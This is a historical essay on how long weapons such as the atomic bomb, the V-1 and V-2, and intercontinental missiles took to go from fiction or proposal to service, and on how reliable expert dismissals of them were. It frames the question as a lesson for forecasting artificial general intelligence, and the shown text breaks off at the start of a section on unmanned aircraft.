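# From fiction to fielded weapon: how long speculative military technologies took, and what the record can tell forecasters of AI

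## What is measured: dating the idea, the proposal and the weapon in service

A speculative military technology is a weapon or military system that has been described but not yet built. Guided missiles, pilotless aircraft, reconnaissance satellites and automatic sentry guns all began as descriptions in novels, patents or staff papers, and armed forces now use them all. Other such ideas took far longer to enter service, and some never have.

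This history interests forecasters of artificial intelligence because some people argue from it that experts' doubts about advanced AI deserve little weight, since experts also dismissed as fantasy many weapons that were later built. Advanced AI here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), computer programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the atomic bomb as its example. The physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and a few years later he built the first nuclear reactor. The essay's lesson is that first intuitions, even a renowned expert's, are often a poor guide to drastic change.

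The argument combines two claims: that weapons pass from fantasy to service quickly enough for a forecaster to plan around, and that a confident "no" from a qualified person carries little information. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A weapon can take eighty years to arrive even though everyone who called it impossible was wrong, and it can arrive in five even though its doubters reasoned well from what was known at the time.

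A lag measures speed as the number of years between a stated start date and a stated end date. A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a forecaster lists twenty weapons that engineers proposed in 1920 and finds that nine were in service by 1945. The twenty weapons are the reference class, and nine in twenty is the base rate of arrival within 25 years. If the forecaster then gives a new device a 45 percent chance of arriving over the same span, the forecast assumes that the device belongs in the same reference class.

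Selection bias arises when cases enter a record because of how they turned out. Someone who starts from weapons now in service and works back to their early critics will find that every weapon arrived and every critic was wrong, even if ninety-nine of every hundred proposals failed. Quotations are selected in a similar way. Doubts about atomic energy became worth reprinting only after the bomb had worked, and even Arthur C. Clarke's well-known account of failed prophecy draws on quotations selected this way.

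### Six dates

The date of an invention depends on what counts as the invention. *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay from the blog The Roots of Progress, gives the example of the aeolipile, a steam-driven spinning device from the first century. Counting it as a steam engine would date the invention to antiquity, but by one analysis James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. The essay treats a device too weak, costly or unreliable to use as a demonstration, not as the invention. For weapons, that rule suggests using the date of entry into service with a military unit.

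Six dates are worth recording for each weapon, and they suit different purposes.

The first appearance of a weapon in fiction is the easiest date to find but the least reliable one to count from. Novelists do not have to explain how a device works, so a reader who knows the finished weapon can match it to almost any ray, bolt or flying machine. With so many candidates, the lag can be thirty years or three hundred, depending on the analyst's taste. The search also runs backwards, from the weapon in service to the story that resembles it. Nobody goes through all the imaginary weapons in old magazines to count how many were eventually built. Fiction does show when the public could first entertain an idea, and occasionally a story inspires an inventor, as Wells's did in the case below.

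The first serious proposal is the earliest document that gives a workable physical or engineering scheme. In principle it is the best start date, because it comes closest to the moment when a well-informed outsider could have begun to forecast the weapon. It is less reliable in practice because analysts judge "workable" with the finished weapon in mind, and because governments keep the best proposals secret, so the outsider could not have read them.

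The first funded programme is the easiest start date to verify because budgets leave records. But governments mostly fund what already looks feasible, so measuring from first funding makes lags look short and leaves out ideas that were never funded.

The end date can be the first working test, first fielding or wide use. The first working test settles whether the weapon is possible, which is usually what people who dismissed the idea had denied. First fielding, when a military unit receives the weapon for operational use, settles whether a force can rely on it. It is the best standard end date because armed forces record it and because a weapon that works in a test may never enter service. Wide use matters most to anyone who cares about consequences, but the threshold is arbitrary. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who scored old forecasts of military technology, also had to set their own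 criterion for success.

Those end dates can be decades apart. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that it takes ten to twenty years to get from a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of deployment at scale. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Almost four decades later he wrote about riding in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, which dropped him somewhere other than the house the app had promised. The operator's fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. These are civilian cases, with many buyers deciding separately. An army at war is a single buyer with an urgent need, so Brooks's figures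 bear more on wide use than on first fielding.

Technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and defence agencies now also use, divide the middle of the sequence more finely. The scale runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in operations). Level 3 is roughly a laboratory proof that the critical function works, and level 7 is a prototype in operational conditions. An idea in a novel is below level 1, a serious proposal is near level 2, and a fielded weapon is at 8 or 9. The levels help an analyst avoid comparing a lag that began with a speculative idea to one that began with a prototype. They do not show how long the next step will take, and weapons from the 1940s can only be graded in hindsight.

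### The atomic bomb, dated five ways

H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. According to the Nuclear Museum, the novel's atomic bomb explodes continuously, like a small volcano, in a world war set in 1956. Wells was wrong about how the bomb would explode, and he set its use eleven years too late. He also placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, a year before Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made it, and people tend to remember predictions that close. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the underlying idea to the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Counting from Soddy instead of Wells adds eleven years to the lag.

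The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Berlin, read Wells in 1932. In London the next year, a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, set him thinking. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he realized that if some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified only in 1932, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told two versions of the story, so the month could be either September or October.

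The year 1933 is more doubtful as the date of a serious proposal. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, which the historian Alex Wellerstein analyzes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In one worked example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus absorbs, emitting another pair. Each reaction triggers just one more, so the chain never multiplies. A full cycle would release about 3.3 million electron volts, compared with roughly 200 million for the fission of one uranium nucleus. The scheme also required bound pairs of neutrons, which no one had observed. Szilard considered a chain that multiplies, but could not name an element that would sustain one. Wellerstein concludes that the patent does not describe a bomb, or really a reactor, and that a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have set it aside.

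Szilard came close to agreeing. He had assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in the last days of 1938 he wrote asking to withdraw it. He did not know that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had that same month bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. A month after his letter, Szilard cabled London to disregard it.

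Fission supplied what the patent lacked, a reaction that released enough neutrons to keep a chain going in principle. Experiments in Paris and New York in March and April 1939 gave averages of 2 and 3.5 neutrons for each nucleus that split (the true figure is about 2.5). But Niels Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only the rare form uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and separating it in quantity looked hopeless. In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. They also suggested a way to assemble it without its going off too early.

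If "workable" is taken literally, that calculation is the first serious proposal, and the lag to Hiroshima is five years. One can argue for 1939 instead. In June of that year Siegfried Flügge published a calculation in Berlin that a sufficient mass of uranium would react completely in under a ten-thousandth of a second, and Szilard filed a new patent application that covered an explosive. The year 1933 is hard to defend from the record, although most popular accounts use it.

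The United States funded the atomic bomb in steps. The U.S. Army (1957) history of the decision to use the bomb dates the American programme from October 1939, with a very modest appropriation that grew into a two-billion-dollar project. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog separates President Roosevelt's decisions into a committee in 1939, a pilot programme in late 1941 and full production under the Army from mid-1942. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, H. D. Smyth's official account from 1945, dates the main administrative reorganisation to December 1941. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces the report by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, on the first full-scale test, in New Mexico at 5.30 on the morning of 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, on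 6 August.

| Start date | Event | Years to August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Wells's novel | 31 |
| 1933 | Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | 12 |
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission | 7 |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls's calculation | 5 |
| Mid-1942 | Full programme under the Army | 3 |

Every row is correct for the same weapon, so a writer can quote 31 years to argue that fiction becomes fact slowly or three years to argue that it happens fast. An average over several weapons is even more misleading if one lag starts from a novel and the next from a contract. The discovery of fission is not one of the six standard dates. It corresponds to readiness level 1, and many weapons have no equivalent because engineers built them from physics that was already known.

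The atomic bomb went from an unexpected laboratory result to use in war in seven years, which is very fast. According to The Roots of Progress, a gap of two or three decades between a scientific discovery and a practical invention is unsurprising. The same essay treats invention as a chance process that speeds up with the pressure to solve a problem and with the people and money available. The bomb had all of these on a wartime scale, but they were not sufficient. Germany had a military office for nuclear research by the summer of 1939, before any other power, and never built a bomb. A record of technologies counts the bomb as one success and leaves out the German failure, which a record of national programmes would have to include.

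### Who doubted the bomb, and why

Rutherford's speech of 11 September 1933 is often quoted as a dismissal of atomic energy, but its wording varies between reports. In the *New York Times* version, which Badash and colleagues use, anyone who says that atomic energy is usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. That condition is missing from the version in *The Times* of London, quoted by Today in Science History, and from *Nature*'s phrase "the merest moonshine", reprinted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011). It is also missing from the cable that ran in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) two days after the speech. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford gives a stronger statement about controlling atomic energy to any commercial value, that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

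The common defence of Rutherford, that he spoke only of existing methods, rests on one newspaper's wording, and a biographer's wording counts against it. The defence is sound on the physics, though. Rutherford had in mind the machine John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used to fire protons at lithium the year before. By Rutherford's 1936 figures, about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, and each hit released some 17 million electron volts. With one-million-volt protons, the method used roughly six million units of energy for every unit released, and nobody has ever made a power source that way.

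Rutherford's 1933 remark was also about power, not weapons. An earlier remark does fit the definition of a dismissal (a dated statement, by a person with relevant expertise, that a weapon is impossible, far off, useless or unaffordable). In April 1914 he told the U.S. National Academy of Sciences that the control over radioactive decay in Wells's new novel "does not at present seem at all promising." That was correct for 24 years. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity.

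Other physicists were divided. When the *New York Herald Tribune* reported the moonshine speech, three of the scientists in the story agreed with Rutherford. A fourth would not believe that discovery had come to an end, and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship." Albert Einstein in 1934, Arthur Eddington in 1935 and Bohr in 1936 all played down the prospect. But Lev Landau correctly said in 1934 that all anyone needed was a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. The optimists judged the timing no better than the sceptics. J. B. S. Haldane, for example, expected eventual success, but only after travel to the moon. The premise that experts called the bomb fantasy is thus about half true, and it is persuasive partly because people tend to quote only the sceptics.

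After the discovery of fission in December 1938, doubts did not last as long. When the news reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" to a colleague that fission could not happen, saw the evidence a few hours later, and within minutes was suggesting that it should release neutrons. Fermi's "Nuts!" also came after the discovery. Badash and colleagues date it to about 1 February 1939, as a reply to Szilard's proposal that physicists keep their results secret. The story on If Anyone Builds It moves straight from the street crossing of 1933 to Fermi's reply, which makes the reply look like a rejection of the original idea. Pressed for a number, Fermi said ten percent, and one success does not refute a forecast of ten percent. By March, with evidence of neutrons, he had agreed to delay publication.

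The doubts that lasted longest concerned cost. Bohr said in April 1939 that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. It took two billion dollars and several purpose-built industrial plants, so he was too pessimistic but nearer the truth than most. When war began, the British scientific advisers Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann thought a bomb impracticable. Their main reason was an estimate of the critical mass, which Frisch and Peierls overturned by calculating it properly, as a few kilograms.

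After the science adviser Vannevar Bush explained the atomic bomb to President Truman in 1945, Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then Truman, told the president, "The bomb will never go off," and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. The quotation comes from Truman's memoirs of 1955, but according to the U.S. Army history, Leahy admitted the error in his own memoirs, so the substance is secure. The first reactor had run more than two years before he spoke, and physicists on the project expected a test within months. Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which did not help him judge a nuclear weapon. The most useful difference between his error and Rutherford's is that Rutherford knew the relevant physics but spoke before fission was discovered, while Leahy spoke six years after the discovery.

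A usable record therefore has to keep the words, the speaker's field and the reason together. The same blank card serves for missiles, drones, satellites and sentries:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Technology | One sentence that says what counts as having it, narrow enough to exclude demonstrations |
| First fiction | Work and year; how closely the device matches; rival claimants |
| First serious proposal | Document, author, year; whether the scheme would have worked; whether it was secret |
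| First funded programme | Who paid, when, and how much; year of full-scale commitment |
| First working test | Place and date |
| First fielding | Country, unit and date; if none, the year in which counting stopped |
| Wide use | Date, and the threshold behind it |
| Dismissals | Speaker and field of expertise; date; exact words and earliest source; the reason or condition; what later removed it |
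| Funding | Total, and whether steady or interrupted |
| War or peace | At the proposal, at full commitment and at fielding; rival programmes and their fate |

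## Guided and ballistic missiles

A guided missile can correct its course after launch. A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engine burns only at the start of its flight, after which it coasts to its target in an arc, like a shell from a gun. The atomic bomb required a new discovery in physics, whereas engineers of the 1930s already knew the physics behind both kinds of missile. At first they lacked efficient pumps and engines. The longest ranges also required a nose cone that would not burn up and a warhead powerful enough to justify sending it so far.

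### Steering by eye and by compass

Around the end of 1939 Germany began work on two bombs that an airman could watch and steer by radio after dropping them. Fritz X fell steeply onto armoured ships, while the Henschel 293 had wings and glided. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán described the programme in *Where We Stand*, an August 1945 survey for the U.S. Army Air Forces, reprinted in *Prophecy Fulfilled* (Gorn 1994). By his account, both bombs became unusable as soon as Germany lost control of the air, because the launching aircraft had to stay close enough to watch the target.

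The date of first use needs checking. Von Kármán gives August 1943 for the Henschel bomb and October for the Fritz X, but a Fritz X sank the Italian battleship *Roma* on 9 September. The August date for the Henschel bomb is reliable, so that is the date to enter on the card. The start date is harder to settle. During the First World War, Siemens flew gliders that an operator steered through a trailing wire. An analyst who accepts those as the first serious proposal gets a lag of nearly thirty years instead of under four.

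The V-1 flying bomb, a small aeroplane with a warhead of about a ton, flew without a pilot or operator. An automatic pilot held it steady, a magnetic compass corrected its heading, and a device that measured distance brought it down when it had flown far enough. The idea dated back at least to 1918, when the U.S. Army flew the Kettering Bug, a pilotless biplane carrying explosives. The obstacle was the engine. In 1935 the inventor Paul Schmidt had a German Air Ministry contract for a pulse-jet, which burns fuel in rapid bursts, but no successful motor ran until 1941. An official then proposed putting the motor in a small airframe because the Army's big rocket was late. In the original design the motor gave no net thrust at 380 miles per hour, and engineers needed nearly a year of wind-tunnel work to fix it.

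The first V-1 launched from a ground ramp, on 24 December 1942, flew about 3,000 yards. In a later test, one flew more than 150 miles and landed half a mile from its aiming point, which was better than the weapon's typical accuracy. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) cites an estimate by Hugh Dryden, von Kármán's deputy, that half the V-1s landed within five miles of the target at a range of 130 miles. That was accurate enough to hit London but little else. The Germans first used the V-1 in combat on 12 June 1944.

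### The V-2 and the arithmetic of rockets

The German Army became interested in large rockets around 1929, partly because the Treaty of Versailles had left it short of artillery. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published a proposal for liquid-fuelled rockets in 1903, and Hermann Oberth, a writer on space travel, had published a technical treatise on them in 1923. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official war history, Oberth's enlarged edition of 1929 may have first caught the Army's attention. Captain Walter Dornberger joined the work in 1931 and soon led it. In January 1932 his superior, Colonel Becker, reported that "the only practical propellant at the moment is still black powder." Dornberger persuaded him to keep funding liquid fuels, and in December 1934 the team sent two liquid-fuelled rockets to a height of nearly a mile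 and a half. In 1936 Dornberger drew up the plan for the weapon that became the V-2.

A rocket's final speed depends on the speed of its exhaust and on how much of its weight is fuel. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone)

The V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons at launch and burned about nine tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen. The ratio of its launch weight to its weight after burnout was a little over three, and the natural logarithm of that ratio was about 1.2. Such a ratio is hard to reach because fuel has to enter the combustion chamber against the pressure inside it. If the designer pressurises the tanks to force the fuel in, their walls must be thick and heavy. A solid-fuel rocket has the same problem along its whole length, since the entire casing serves as the combustion chamber. The V-2 used a pump, driven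 by a small power unit that ran on hydrogen peroxide, to force the fuel into a strong, compact chamber, so its tanks could stay thin.

Over a few hundred miles, a rocket's range is roughly the square of its final speed, divided by the acceleration of gravity. In the first fully successful test, on 3 October 1942, a V-2 reached about 3,300 miles per hour. The formula gives a range of 138 miles; by the official history's estimate, the rocket flew about 120. Because the speed is squared, a one percent error in speed shifts the point of impact by two percent of the range, or four miles at a range of 200.

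Steering therefore depended mostly on timing. Gyroscopes kept the V-2 on its heading by moving vanes behind the fins and in the exhaust, and tilted it gradually away from the vertical. The engine had to stop exactly when the rocket reached the right speed and angle, either on a radio signal from the ground or when an onboard instrument had added up enough acceleration. After that the rocket was in free fall. Dryden put its accuracy at about ten miles at a range of 200 miles.

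The Germans first fired the V-2 in combat on 8 September 1944, almost two years after that test. In the meantime, warheads exploded too early, rival offices mismanaged production, and in August 1943 British bombers struck the research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic. Hitler also had doubts. An engine test in 1939 had not convinced him that the rocket would soon matter, and in 1943, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, he dreamed that it would never reach England. A report from Dornberger and a film of the October launch, which the engineer Wernher von Braun presented, changed his mind.

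### Lord Cherwell and the sixty-ton rocket

British officials could have known about the rocket from the start of the war. In November 1939 an anonymous informant sent the naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned gyroscopically stabilised rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde. Some suspected a hoax because they thought no single person could know so much, and for three years the intelligence services learned almost nothing more. The question came up again in the spring of 1943, prompted by the conversations of captured generals and by aerial photographs of Peenemünde that showed what looked like very large rockets.

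British specialists who worked with cordite, a solid propellant, calculated that a cordite rocket would have to weigh sixty tons or more to reach London from France, with a warhead of several tons. Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe in such a rocket because he thought nobody could make so large a leap from the small rockets then in use. He suggested that the objects in the photographs might be dummies meant to distract attention from a pilotless aircraft, which he considered a much more likely weapon. He predicted that after the war the rocket would turn out to be a mare's nest, an imaginary discovery.

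The rocket's size depended on its fuel. Becker had held the same view of propellants in 1932, before his own staff proved him wrong. In the autumn of 1943 Isaac Lubbock, an engineer whose team had run a British engine on petrol and liquid oxygen, explained that a liquid-fuelled rocket could be far smaller. Cherwell reportedly replied that fitting a 4,000-horsepower turbine into twenty inches was lunacy. The V-2's turbine produced about 600 horsepower. Wreckage from a test rocket that crashed in Sweden in June 1944 settled the matter. By late August British investigators had concluded that the weapon weighed about 13 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton.

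Cherwell was right that no sixty-ton rocket existed, and right about the pilotless aircraft, which reached London almost three months before the V-2. His mistake was to apply a calculation about cordite to rockets in general. His doubts about the atomic bomb had also come from a wrong estimate, in that case of the critical mass. Each time he needed the correct value of one number, and a better general understanding of physics would not have helped him. Lubbock could have supplied the figure for rockets in 1943.

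### Two opinions of 22 August 1945

A week after Japan's surrender, two of the most senior scientific advisers in the United States gave opposite opinions on long-range rockets, on the same day by Gainor's dating. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, told military planners he doubted that anyone could ever build a rocket like the V-2 with a range of more than 1,000 miles. Von Kármán issued *Where We Stand*, which included a drawing of a "6000-Mile Rocket" flying from the United States to Japan.

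Von Kármán had just come back from questioning German scientists, who had completed drawings and computations for a transatlantic weapon. An 85-ton booster would accelerate a winged V-2 to 3,600 feet per second, and the V-2's own motor would take it to 8,600. The Germans expected a range of about 3,000 miles, which looks very optimistic, because a rocket at that speed would coast only about 440 miles and the wings would have had to supply most of the distance by gliding. Von Kármán wrote that a missile with two or more stages might reach 17,000 miles per hour, close to the speed of a real intercontinental missile, and fly several thousand miles, with wings mainly for control. He also saw that the missile could be less precise because the atomic bomb destroyed so wide an area. The Air Force changed its policy on the basis of that argument nine years later.

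Von Kármán gave no dates for these forecasts, and he favoured missiles with wings. He expected some future bombers to be rockets and others to be pilotless jets. Historians have read him in opposite ways. Gainor presents him as impressed by the German designs, while Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, written for the tenth anniversary of the Air Force's programme, counts him among the scientists with "blind spots" because his group put jets first and thought ballistic missiles were far off. The text supports both readings. Anyone who counts von Kármán as right should also note that the Air Force followed his preference for winged missiles, which led to a dead end.

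On 3 December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years." Most quotations stop there, but Arthur C. Clarke's account of failed prophecy includes what came next. Bush said he was annoyed by people who wrote of a rocket carrying an atomic bomb from one continent to another, "so directed as to be a precise weapon" that would land on a chosen target such as a city. He did not think anyone in the world knew how to do that. His claim therefore covered the range, the atomic warhead and the accuracy to hit a city. No engineer could achieve any of these in 1945, and combining them took 14 years. But Bush also advised the public to leave such a weapon out of its thinking, which did not follow from the engineering.

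Other witnesses at the same hearings disagreed. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Philip Morrison, all veterans of the atomic project, spoke favourably of missiles with atomic warheads. In 1946 Lawrence Hafstad, one of the country's leading missile experts, predicted that the weapons would come, but slowly, because they needed many separate advances.

Bush explained his reasons in a 1949 book. He thought the V-2 was already near the limit for a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel. More stages would extend the range, he conceded, but at an "astronomical" cost. He also argued that while atomic bombs were scarce and expensive, nobody would entrust one to a complicated and possibly erratic carrier. He was right that the V-2 was poor value. Germany fired 3,745 of them with warheads of just under a ton each, so together they carried little more than a third of the load of one of the ten-thousand-ton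 air raids Bush used for comparison. His other points held as long as warheads stayed heavy and scarce.

### What removed the obstacles

While the two men disagreed, the Army Air Forces hired the aircraft maker Convair in 1946 to study a 5,000-mile missile under the name MX-774. Convair's engineers made the rocket's skin serve as the wall of its fuel tanks, kept the thin shell rigid with internal pressure, and steered by swivelling the engines. They also let the warhead separate, so that only it had to survive re-entry. Budget cuts at the end of 1946 reduced missile funding from $29 million to $13 million. The Army Air Forces cancelled MX-774 in July 1947 because even a two-stage version, fuelled by alcohol, would reach only 1,500 miles, and because nobody knew what material would protect a warhead on re-entry. They kept two winged missiles, Snark and Navaho. Convair spent its remaining money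 on three test flights in 1948, all of which ended early.

The objections were sound at the time. In a 1946 study for the Air Force, the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a 6,000-mile rocket needed a launch speed of 4.4 miles per second, nearly five times the V-2's. With the V-2's exhaust speed of roughly 1.3 miles per second, a single-stage rocket would have to be about 97 percent fuel to reach that speed. A warhead returning at nearly five times the V-2's speed carries more than twenty times as much energy per pound, and most of that energy turns into heat. In 1950 General John Sessums pressed a panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers for a stronger ballistic programme. According to Schwiebert, they laughed him out of the room and asked whether he was selling a meteorite.

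Accuracy looked like the worst problem. From 1947 the Air Force required half of its missiles to land within 1,500 feet of the aiming point at ranges of up to 5,000 nautical miles, an error of one part in 20,000 at full range. The V-2 had managed about one part in 20, so designers needed a thousandfold improvement. General William Richardson, who ran the Air Force's guided-missile planning, doubted that a missile could do this unless its warhead was controlled all the way down, so he preferred winged missiles.

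These obstacles were overcome within a few years of each other. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* lists three: the weight of the bomb, the range, and the nose cone. More powerful engines extended the range. In 1952 engineers found that a blunt nose with a thick copper shield could absorb the heat of re-entry. A blunt shape pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it, and the air carries away much of the heat.

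The thermonuclear bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger one by fusing hydrogen, did most to change the verdict on long-range missiles, because it relaxed the requirements for both accuracy and warhead weight. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of explosive power, so a one-megaton bomb, about fifty times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, destroys buildings out to nearly four times the distance. It could therefore miss by miles and still ruin a city, and it could also be light. In January 1951 the Air Force had hired Convair again, for a missile called Atlas. According to Neufeld (1990), an official history of the programme, the specification called for an 8,000-pound atomic warhead, a range of 5,000 nautical miles and the same accuracy of 1,500 feet. The thermonuclear warhead that Atlas eventually carried weighed under 1,700 pounds.

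None of that existed when the decision came. The first hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in November 1952, weighed more than sixty tons. A panel of Air Force advisers on nuclear weapons, chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann, expected much lighter ones within a few years. Trevor Gardner, a young official who believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, then put von Neumann in charge of a strategic missile committee code-named Teapot. In February 1954 the committee proposed accepting a miss of two or three nautical miles, about ten times the old limit. According to the National Park Service, it judged that the Air Force could have a working missile within six years if it committed the people and money. That forecast relied on the earlier one about lighter warheads. Tests in the Pacific that March confirmed that hydrogen bombs could be far smaller.

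On 14 May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority. The first Atlas flew in June 1957, one flew its full range in November 1958, and on 31 October 1959 the first Atlas with a nuclear warhead went on alert at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The 1953 plan, a compromise between the Air Staff in Washington and the command that ran development, had called for an operational missile by 1965.

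| Date | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1945 | Bush | A 3,000-mile rocket with an accurate atomic warhead is impossible for many years | On alert after 14 years |
| Spring 1947 | Military scientists, to a Convair lobbyist | Missiles beyond 3,000 miles are at least 25 years off | On alert after 12 years |
| March 1947 | General Ira Eaker | Five years, with an effort equal to the atomic bomb's | 5½ years from top priority |
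| May 1947 | General Benjamin Chidlaw | No tangible results from a 5,000-mile rocket for 8 to 10 years | First Atlas flight after 10 years |
| July 1948 | Air Force Guided Missiles Branch | A long-range nuclear missile by 1960, at $64 million a year | On alert in 1959, at far greater cost |
| 1953 | Air Staff and development command | Operational by 1965 | On alert in 1959 |
| February 1954 | Teapot committee | Six years | 5 years and 8 months |

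Several of the people who slowed the missile's development forecast its timing well. Chidlaw, who ordered the cancellation of MX-774, was right about when a 5,000-mile rocket would fly, although his order may have helped make him right. Eaker made his date conditional on a level of effort, and it held once that effort was made. The 1965 date was at least five years too late because it assumed slow funding. The Guided Missiles Branch had the date right for a missile of this general kind but was badly wrong about cost. The Air Force planned $1.3 billion for all its ballistic missiles in fiscal year 1958 alone.

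### Were the sceptics reasonable?

Schwiebert, the historian of the Air Force command that built the missiles, thought the country had lost "many precious years" because of leading scientists' doubts. He points to the cancellation in 1947, the revival in 1951 and what he calls a snail's pace until 1953. He names von Kármán and Bush among those who misjudged the weapon. He defends the pilots, saying that the Air Force did exactly what the scientists recommended.

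Gainor also finds that the Air Force took expert advice, but he thinks the advice was good. He argues that the limited power of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of the engineering explain the low priority before 1954 better than any attachment to piloted aircraft. He says earlier critics worked backwards from the shock of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. This is another example of selection bias. The National Park Service still gives the older explanation, describing an Air Force in which promotion depended on flying and officers had little reason to welcome a weapon without a pilot.

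The Soviet programme is the nearest thing to a test of the two views. Stalin's government set out to build a very long-range rocket years before it had a bomb that would fit on one, which is what Schwiebert thinks the Americans should have done. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, flew in 1957 and entered service in 1959, the same years as Atlas. Designers had sized it for a heavy warhead, which made it a clumsy weapon but an excellent space launcher. An American programme at full speed from 1947 would probably have produced a similar missile, perhaps a little sooner, but lighter bombs would soon have made it obsolete.

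The comparison does not fully excuse the sceptics. By the National Park Service's account, the obstacles had been solved in principle by 1952, but full commitment came only in 1954, so doubt and bureaucratic argument caused a delay of perhaps two years. The Air Force's accuracy rule is harder to excuse. Von Kármán had pointed out in 1945 that an atomic warhead eased the problem, yet the Air Force kept a limit of 1,500 feet for a weapon meant to destroy cities. It had reasons to want accuracy, since a missile flies only once and bombs were scarce, but the strict limit was part of why the missile seemed impossible.

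Some of the spending on winged missiles also helped ballistic missile development. Snark served only from 1959 to 1961 and Navaho never entered service, but Navaho's rocket engine became the basis for the engines of the Atlas ballistic missile.

### The record card and the lags

The figures in brackets on the card below are years to first fielding. Jules Verne's novel *The Begum's Fortune* (1879), in which a giant gun fires on a distant city, is only a loose match for the long-range missiles.

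| Field | Guided bombs | V-1 | V-2 | Intercontinental missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fiction | No agreed candidate | No agreed candidate | Verne, 1879 (65) | Verne, 1879 (80) |
| First serious proposal | Siemens gliders, about 1915 (28) | Kettering Bug, 1918 (26) | Oberth, 1923 (21) | Von Kármán, 1945 (14) |
| First funded programme | About 1939 (4) | Motor contract, 1935 (9) | German Army, 1931 (13) | MX-774, 1946 (13) |
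| Full commitment to the weapon | About 1939 (4) | 1941 (3) | 1936 (8) | May 1954 (5) |
| First working test | Before mid-1943 | December 1942 (1½) | October 1942 (2) | R-7, August 1957; Atlas, November 1958 (1) |
| First fielding | August 1943 | June 1944 | September 1944 | Atlas on alert, October 1959 |
| Wide use | 1943–44 | 1944 | 1944–45 | Late 1960s |
| Main dismissals | None prominent | None prominent | Becker on liquid fuel, 1932; Cherwell, 1943 | Bush, 1945 and 1949 |
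| Funding | Steady | Steady from 1941 | Long and costly, about $500 million | Interrupted 1947–51, then very large |
| War or peace | War | War | Peace, then war | Peace, with a rival programme |

The choice of first serious proposal matters most for the V-2. Counting from Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper instead of Oberth's work would lengthen the lag from 21 years to 41, but few people outside Russia knew of that paper. Oberth is the better starting point because the German Army read him, although he was writing about travel to the planets. Dornberger's 1936 plan was the first document to describe the weapon itself.

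All four weapons entered service three to eight years after full commitment, in peace as well as in war. The time before commitment varied far more, and little of it was spent on engineering. Between the last MX-774 flight in December 1948 and the Atlas contract of January 1951, the Air Force funded almost no work on an intercontinental ballistic missile beyond Convair's research on guidance. Those two years count as much towards the 14-year lag as the years when thousands of people were building the missile.

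## Unmanned aircraft

In March 1918, about ten months after the U.S. Navy agreed to pay for an unmanned aircraft, one flew as planned. The first strike by an armed Predator, the American drone that made such aircraft famous, came 83 years later. Long-range missiles were not practical until bombs became lighter and engines improved. Drones worked early, though badly, but for most of the century armed forces had other ways to do the same job.

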